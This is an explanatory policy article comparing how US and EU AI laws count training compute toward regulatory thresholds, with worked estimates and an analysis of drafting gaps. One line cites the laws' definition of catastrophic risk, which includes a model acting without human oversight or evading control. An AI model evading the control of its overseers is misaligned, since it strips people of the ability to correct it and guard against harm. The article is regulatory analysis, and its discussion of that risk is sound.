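# How AI laws define the training compute that triggers obligations

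## What is training compute, and which laws use it as a trigger?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models to regulate. They set a trigger threshold, which is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the American texts. Developers of models above the threshold take on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents, but exceeding it is lawful. None of the laws compared here sets a training cap, which is an amount of compute that no one may legally exceed.

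The threshold is a single number, but deciding what compute counts toward it is harder, because a developer usually trains a model in several stages, may start from somebody else's model and may use data that other models generated. Six texts handle these complications differently: US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025), California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024), the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act in its original and amended versions.

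### Operations, totals and speeds

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. AI chips mostly work with floating-point numbers, which store a value as digits plus an exponent, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also includes integer operations, because the arithmetic of AI training could change. The American texts include integer operations too.

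FLOP, a total count of floating-point operations, is easy to confuse in print with FLOP/s, the number of operations performed per second. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s in a common number format. At that rate, it completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

Legislators sometimes use both units. The text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), set a threshold for models at 10^26 operations and defined a "computing cluster" partly by a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach the model threshold.

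### The stages of making a model

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. Pre-training is the first, large run, in which the model learns its general abilities from a broad body of data. All later training is post-training. Fine-tuning, for instance, continues training on additional data, often a smaller set the developer chose for a particular task or style of answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

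Synthetic data and distillation also complicate the count. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generated, and generating it also takes operations. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Much of the smaller model's ability can then come from compute used to train the larger one.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, describe pre-training, and that recalculating the total for every fine-tuned version would be impractical for developers. They also considered fine-tuning too small to matter, usually around 1% of pre-training compute and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. This last reason has weakened the most, since it relies on figures from 2024 and becomes less convincing as developers use more compute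 for post-training. Even at the time, they estimated that post-training techniques could improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York chose to include later training in the total.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers estimate training compute rather than counting each operation, and there are two standard methods. The European Commission (2025) describes both in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, with worked examples from real but unnamed models.

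One method starts from the model's design. For a large language model of the usual type (a dense transformer, in which every parameter works on every piece of text), the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at roughly twice the cost. Two operations plus four makes six. One of the Commission's models has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

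6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

A model's size alone is a poor guide to this total. Another of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the larger model, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, well above that model's total.

The alternative is to work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so U is always below 1. The Commission applies the formula to an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 hours of A100 time. With a rounded peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the sum is

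(200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The 50% is a guess. At 40%, the same chip-hours give about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU presumes that a model above 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose AI model, a category with lighter duties than the one that begins at 10^25. This image generator would therefore be above the 10^23 threshold at 50% and below it at 40%.

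The thresholds for the most advanced models are far higher. At the Commission's figures of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, Nvidia H100 chips would need about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, or roughly three months on 25,000 chips. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take a tenth of that. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, compute would grow from the lower threshold to the higher in about twenty months.

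### Why legislators chose compute

The main argument for using compute as a trigger is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Researchers have found that these models make smaller errors in predicting data, and that models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. All of these relationships are imprecise, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

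The main advantage of training compute over better proxies is that developers can estimate it before training begins, because they plan large runs in detail. They can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. By the time of release, they can calculate the total compute used. A law can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less able, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. A company that rents out chips can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

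Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold helps keep small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million. These figures exclude staff and experiments, and they assume a chip rental price that Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic. Few start-ups or university groups spend that much on one training run. But a fixed threshold gradually reaches developers with smaller budgets, because the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, according to an estimate the paper cites.

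California's legislature sought much the same qualities in SB 53, which is now in force. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. One of the legislature's stated aims was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

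Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler proposed using compute thresholds only as an "initial filter" to identify the few models that need closer scrutiny. Evaluations of each model's capabilities would then determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. Under their proposal, most AI rules, including those on discrimination and copyright, would not depend on compute.

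In their view, Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act mostly fit this pattern. SB 1047 tied more obligations to the threshold. Before starting to train a model above it, a developer would have needed the ability to shut the model down completely.

### The six texts and their legal status

The table gives the main threshold in each text. "Operations" means integer or floating-point operations.

| Text | Date | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
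|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Notice to the government; reports on the security of the model's parameters and on adversarial testing | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Introduced February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Before training: cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol. Later: risk assessment, yearly outside audits and incident reports | Vetoed on 29 September 2024; never became law |
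| EU AI Act | Published July 2024 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force, as amended in July 2026; duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Enacted 29 September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days. If revenue exceeds $500 million: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
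| RAISE Act as signed (New York) | December 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Safety protocol and safeguards before release; incident reports within 72 hours; no release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Replaced by the amended version |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | 27 March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Largely as in SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; developers with revenue above $500 million must also register | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

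California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. SB 53 became law exactly a year later. It sets its training-compute threshold at the same number of operations but imposes much lighter duties.

New York took a similar path in three months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article with one much closer to SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) to $1 million and $3 million (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to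 the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By mid-November the state had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It mainly postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which apply regardless of training compute. The law firm Steptoe lists no change to the compute threshold among the key amendments, and the duties on general-purpose models continued without interruption.

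Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider (the EU's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name) up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

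The American entries in the table may change again. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted its own frontier-model law. Cooley noted that the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. An override could affect the thresholds in California and New York.

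## How did Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047 define the compute that counted?

Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047, the first two American texts to set a compute threshold, both set it at 10^26 operations, and neither defined training. Neither is in force today, but their drafting still matters. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, paired 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test, as SB 1047 had done.

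### The order's interim figures

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, how they protected the models' parameters, and the results of adversarial tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

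Executive Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model mostly by what it could do. Such a model had tens of billions of parameters, was useful in many contexts, and was good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Section 4.2(b) added a threshold that was easier to check in advance, covering any model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

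The phrase "was trained using" in Executive Order 14110 ties the compute to the model rather than to a particular run or company, which suggests counting all the compute that went into the model. But the order did not list what to include. A developer could not tell from the text whether to count fine-tuning as well as pre-training, the compute another company had used to train the model the developer started from, or the compute used to generate synthetic data.

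The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is clearer because it covers both kinds of arithmetic at any precision. Chips process low-precision numbers faster than high-precision ones, but each operation counted as one either way.

For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. At the speed and utilisation the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100, that takes about 56,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips running for just over three weeks. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, it costs roughly $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The provision did not define "primarily", so a developer that used 10^24 operations to train a model on equal parts protein sequences and scientific papers could reasonably have disagreed with the government about whether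 it had to report.

The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. It applied to machines in a single data centre that were "transitively connected" by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, meaning that two machines could belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joined them, even without a direct connection. Using the Commission's figure for the H100's peak speed, a cluster would need about 100,000 of these chips to reach the threshold. Its owner had to report it even if no one had used it to train a model above 10^26 operations.

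Section 4.2(c) combined the model and cluster figures for a different purpose. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department decided which models had that potential, the order presumed that a model had it if the model "requires" more than 10^26 operations and is trained on a cluster of the size just described. Section 4.2(b), by contrast, applied to any model above 10^26 operations, regardless of the hardware used to train it.

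The order's 10^26, 10^23 and 10^20 figures were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own "technical conditions" for models and clusters. The order directed the department to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence before setting the conditions, and to update them regularly.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, concluded that it was unclear whether Executive Order 14110 counted fine-tuning, and warned that developers could use the gap to build stronger models without reporting them. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. If both stages count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company must report. If only pre-training counts, it does not have to report, but a rival that used the same 1.1 × 10^26 operations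 entirely for pre-training would have to.

Their remedy was to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4%. The company in the example would have to report, since its fine-tuning comes to 22%. But a company that pre-trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with 10^25 would not have to report, even though its total is 1.05 × 10^26, because its fine-tuning is only about 11% of the original. A rule that added up all training compute would avoid this second cut-off, but developers would have to keep track of many small training jobs.

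The question had little practical effect while the order was in force. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Before the department had written a rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September 2024, the bureau published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required companies to notify it every quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days.

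The proposal did include a definition of training:

> any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power

Pre-training and fine-tuning both qualified, and the rule listed reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of fine-tuning. Generating synthetic data would apparently fall outside the definition, because the model producing the data is not learning as it does so.

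This settled whether fine-tuning was training, but not whether a developer had to add its compute to that of pre-training. Under the proposed rule, the duty to notify arose from "conducting any AI model training run" that used more than 10^26 operations, whereas the order had applied its threshold to a model. The rule did not require developers to add runs together. On the most natural reading, the company with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning had conducted two runs, both below the threshold, and did not have to notify the government.

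A bureau official might instead have argued that pre-training and fine-tuning formed a single process, because the definition covers "training or training run" together and describes both as "any process". That argument would be strained, because the same definition treats pre-training and fine-tuning as different settings for training. It would also have invited a dispute with every company near the threshold. A sentence on whether to add up compute across stages would have prevented such disputes.

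The proposal was more precise than the order on smaller points. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which the proposal counted as two operations. Counting each combined step once would roughly halve the total, so a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would come to about 0.8 × 10^26. The two-operation convention also matches the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

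The proposal kept the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, but it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share one data centre. It also specified that computing speed be measured "without sparsity". Some chips can skip certain multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise a top speed about twice as high on that basis. The order had left unclear which of the two speeds an owner should use.

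The bureau dropped models trained mainly on biological data from the main rule and planned to cover them in a separate survey. The duty to notify applied to American citizens, permanent residents, American organisations and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said all of them were well-resourced technology companies.

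The proposed rule never took effect. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and his freeze on new regulations paused the rule, which the Biden administration had not finalised, according to the policy analyst Robusto in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*. Robusto thought the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information from industry for national defence, and some Republicans in Congress considered this a misuse of the act. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The order's interim figures were therefore the only ones the federal government applied under it.

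### SB 1047's two tests

California's bill took the order's wording and added a price. In the version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a "covered model" had to meet two tests at once. Its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and that compute cost more than $100 million. (A separate test applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model.)

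Like the order, the bill did not define training. It defined fine-tuning only as further training of a model that was already covered, or of a derivative of one. So the company that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then added 2 × 10^25 was not "fine-tuning" in the bill's sense, because its model was not yet covered when the second stage began. The second stage may have counted as more training, but nothing in the bill confirmed this.

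The price test was more carefully drafted. It required developers to use the average market price of cloud compute, so a company that owned its chips could not claim a lower cost because its electricity was cheap. It used prices at the start of training, so a later fall in prices made no difference. The test counted only the cost of compute, not salaries or data.

Under SB 1047, the cost of training compute was to be "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The developer therefore made the first assessment, and the definition specified no price index, type of chip or length of rental contract. Cloud companies charge less per hour for longer commitments, so a developer whose training cost was near the $100 million threshold could probably have justified a figure on either side of it.

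Because a model had to meet both tests, the real threshold was whichever was harder to reach. If p is the price of one operation in dollars, the bill covered models that used more than

max(10^26, $100 million ÷ p)

operations. As compute gets cheaper, p falls and the second quantity grows. On Heim and Koessler's figures ($70 million for 10^26 operations in 2024, with the price per operation halving every 2.1 years), a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train moves out of scope in one halving:

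- **Training starts in 2024:** 2 × $70 million = $140 million, so the bill covers the model.
- **Training starts 2.1 years later:** 2 × $35 million = $70 million, so it does not.

The model and any danger it poses are the same in both cases. On these figures, the effective threshold was about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would have doubled to about 2.9 × 10^26 by the later date. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the 2024 figure assumes a low rental price and demand can push cloud prices up for a while. A higher starting price would delay the rise in the threshold but not prevent it. Inflation would have raised the threshold slightly more, since the bill increased the $100 million each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer prices.

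SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency replace the 10^26 figure from 1 January 2027, and the figure would have stayed in place if the agency issued no regulation. The agency would have had no power to change the $100 million threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, presented this limit as a protection for smaller companies, because only a new law could change the dollar threshold. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the agency could have narrowed the law by raising the compute figure, but it could not have widened the law by lowering it, because models below the dollar threshold would still have been excluded.

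As training gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold gradually reaches developers with smaller budgets. The bill's price test would have prevented this, but the bill would also have stopped covering models of a given capability once they became cheap enough, which is also when more people could afford to make them.

### The draft that covered models of similar performance

An earlier draft of SB 1047, dated 16 May 2024 and quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, also covered models trained with enough compute that they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would measure performance with benchmarks commonly used for the most advanced general models.

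The clause dealt with a known weakness of compute thresholds, which is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If developers later matched a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using only 2 × 10^25, the draft would have covered the new model, but a plain 10^26 threshold would not have.

The words "in 2024" set the standard at a fixed level of performance, and the compute needed to reach that level falls every year. If the words were removed, the standard could instead be whatever 10^26 operations achieve at the time, which rises as methods improve. The drafters seem to have wavered over the phrase. According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to remove it, yet it appears in the May text.

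By the Assembly committee's hearing on 18 June, the price test had replaced the similar-performance clause. Wiener explained the change as a way to spare small developers. Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report from the time, quotes him as saying "We're not looking to cover startups", nor people "creating smaller models". Both parts of the change fit his explanation, since the price floor kept out companies with small budgets and dropping the clause kept out small, efficient models that performed as well as large ones.

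The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the new definition severely weakened it. He was right that it covered less, and the difference would have grown each year, because the May draft would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as methods improved, while the final bill would have stopped covering them as prices fell.

There was still a good case for dropping the clause, because it removed the certainty that a plain compute count offers before training. Under the May draft, a developer below 10^26 operations would have had to predict how its unfinished model would score on benchmarks that the definition did not name, and judge whether a regulator would find the prediction reasonable. A large company could hire people to do that, but the uncertainty would have burdened a start-up even if its model turned out to be exempt.

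### The veto

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, still vetoed the narrowed bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he called it a key question whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors" (Newsom, 2024), and he objected to the bill's answer on two grounds.

Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill burdened harmless uses. It took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Newsom wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities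 were developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Wiener replied, as many supporters did, that the criticisms conflicted with each other. He said the governor's message faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the text could still be amended. His office published the statement as *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, along with comments from the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The sponsors warned about catastrophic risks and the power of the technology industry, but none of them defended the threshold itself.

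*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by thezvi, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, another supporter of the bill, who argued that there are very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers low for start-ups. thezvi, also a supporter, argued that a sufficiently capable general model can serve almost any purpose once it is public, so rules on particular uses come too late and only the developer can prevent the worst outcomes. Both doubted that Newsom would have signed a broader bill, and thezvi noted that the governor had earlier worried about a chilling effect on small companies.

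Wiener's reply that Newsom's two complaints conflict is only partly right, because a threshold can miss some dangerous models and also catch some harmless ones. The complaint about harmless uses is the weaker of the two, because SB 1047 did require an evaluation of actual risk. The bill used compute to decide which developers had to assess their models, and those developers then had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it. However, the duties that applied before training did not depend on the result of that assessment.

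The complaint about small, specialised models is harder to dismiss. Even the May draft would not have fully addressed it, since a model built for one dangerous task can do badly on tests of general ability. But the complaint supports adding a lower threshold for such models rather than abandoning thresholds. The executive order already had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, while SB 1047 had no equivalent.

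## How do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define it now?

SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, share one definition of a frontier model. It is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and the total must include compute for:

- "the original training run"
- any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning
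- "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model"

California's legislature wrote the clause, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's legislators copied it into the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* without changing its substance.

The list settles the main question that Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 left open. The company that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 would now have made a frontier model, because both stages count toward the model's total. This is called cumulative counting. The clause sets no minimum size for fine-tuning, such as the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. As Cooley points out, post-training could therefore push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not.

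### What the clause leaves open

Both laws define a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fail the first condition, however much compute its training used. The executive order had a special threshold for such models, but neither state has one.

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also comes from the order. The Commerce Department proposed counting a combined multiply-and-add step as two operations, but neither state adopted that convention, so a developer could in theory count each step as one and halve its total.

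The clause doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is a bigger gap. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^12 operations per token. If a developer has that model write 100 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth to train a new model, generating the data takes about 10^26 operations, as much as the threshold.

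The more natural reading excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating data is neither a training run nor a modification of an existing model, and a developer that buys synthetic data may not know how much compute went into it. A regulator could still argue that this compute counts, because the total "shall include" the listed items, which suggests that other items might belong in it, and compute "for" a training run could cover preparing the data.

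In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates its own attempts during training and can't learn without them, so the compute for those attempts is much more clearly compute "for" reinforcement learning. Generating text therefore probably counts in one stage of training but not in another.

Developers also use auxiliary models to help make other models. A common example is a reward model, which scores attempts during reinforcement learning. Running the reward model is part of reinforcement learning, as is generating the attempts. Training it beforehand is harder to classify, partly because a developer may use one reward model for several products and the clause has no rule for dividing the compute among them.

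In distillation, the auxiliary model is the larger model that the smaller one learns from. Curl (2025) argued in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that California may need to count the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total. Otherwise a developer could train a very capable model, distil it, and release only a smaller version that stays under the threshold. The developer would still have duties because of the larger model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report on the version people use or report incidents involving it.

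The threshold applies to the compute a model "was trained using". If a developer abandons a run after 6 × 10^25 operations and starts again from scratch, the first run should not count, because it contributed nothing to the final model. If the developer instead continues from the parameters the first run produced, both runs count. The clause doesn't address operations lost when a run fails and restarts from a copy saved a few days earlier, though these would rarely be enough to matter.

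The word "material" could cause more argument. The phrase "other material modifications" implies that fine-tuning is itself a material modification. That could mean that all fine-tuning counts, or that it counts only when it is material. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Under the second reading, the developer might argue that the extra 2% is not material and doesn't count. The clause refers to "any" later fine-tuning, which favours counting all of it. The dispute only affects models that would be just below the threshold without the fine-tuning.

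Neither law specifies whether "material" refers to the compute a modification takes or to its effect on the model. A short training run can greatly change a model's behaviour while adding almost nothing to the total compute. Both laws use a different phrase, "substantially modified", for changes to a frontier model that require a new transparency report, and large developers must explain how they decide which changes qualify. Neither law has a similar requirement for "material", so developers have to decide what it means.

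### The definition New York repealed

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 had two ways for a model to qualify as a frontier model. Under the main one, according to the New York State Senate's text, a model needed more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Compute cost was to be calculated in the same way as under SB 1047, so falling prices would have narrowed the act's scope too.

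New York's cost test was also narrower in that it counted only compute for the "final training run". Suppose a developer used 1.5 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for post-training. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, pre-training would cost about $105 million and post-training about $35 million. AI companies often use "final training run" to mean the main run, as opposed to the experiments before it, and on that reading the act covered the model. The act did not cover the model if the phrase meant only the last stage of training.

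The other route covered models made by distilling a frontier model, provided the compute cost of the distilled model exceeded $5 million. At the same prices, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations, or a fourteenth of the main threshold. This dealt directly with the gap that Curl described, but the drafting left several ways around it:

- It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Using a larger model to score a smaller one's attempts in reinforcement learning fell outside it.
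- The smaller model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, and the act set no test for similarity.
- The larger model had to qualify under the main route, so a model distilled from an already distilled model was exempt.

The act also placed all its duties on "large developers", which limited the distillation route further. A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Anyone with a model that qualified under the main route had already spent that much on a single run, so the spending requirement mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had no duties under the act if that was its only frontier model.

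Cooley says the original act also required a developer to spend more than $5 million on a single model, but the signed text used that figure only for distillation.

Hochul wanted changes for a different reason, objecting in a memo that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a 2026 summary by the law firm DWT). The December text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, about a week before she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the whole article, substituted California's definitions and moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

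New York's new definition is more specific about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also covers some models that the old one missed, because it has no cost test. But New York now has no rule on distillation, and a developer could cite the repeal as evidence that legislators meant to exclude distilled models. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but the amendment replaced the whole text at once with wording borrowed from California, so legislators may not have made a separate decision about distillation.

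### Two tiers of developer

Both laws now divide developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, counting compute the developer "has used, or intends to use". A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it | SB 53 (in effect) | Amended RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
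|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes | No |
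| Publish and follow a safety framework, reviewed yearly | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to transparency reports | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
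| File ownership and contact details and pay towards the cost of oversight | Large frontier developers | No | Yes |

Both laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control.

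The duties on smaller frontier developers are light. Their transparency reports must give basic facts such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, most of which a company would publish anyway. Civil penalties for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under either act.

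### Company size or model?

According to a July analysis for the California Assembly (2025), a committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to SB 53, alongside the compute test, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly (2025).

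Considering a company's size makes sense because writing a safety framework and assessing a model's risks takes specialist staff, which a company with large revenue can more easily afford. Revenue is also simple to establish, since a company knows the previous year's figure from its accounts and outsiders can check it if the company publishes them. Unlike the old cost test, a revenue test doesn't exempt a large company's models as compute gets cheaper.

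The case for regulating by model is that the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's income. California's legislature partly conceded this in SB 53, where it found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

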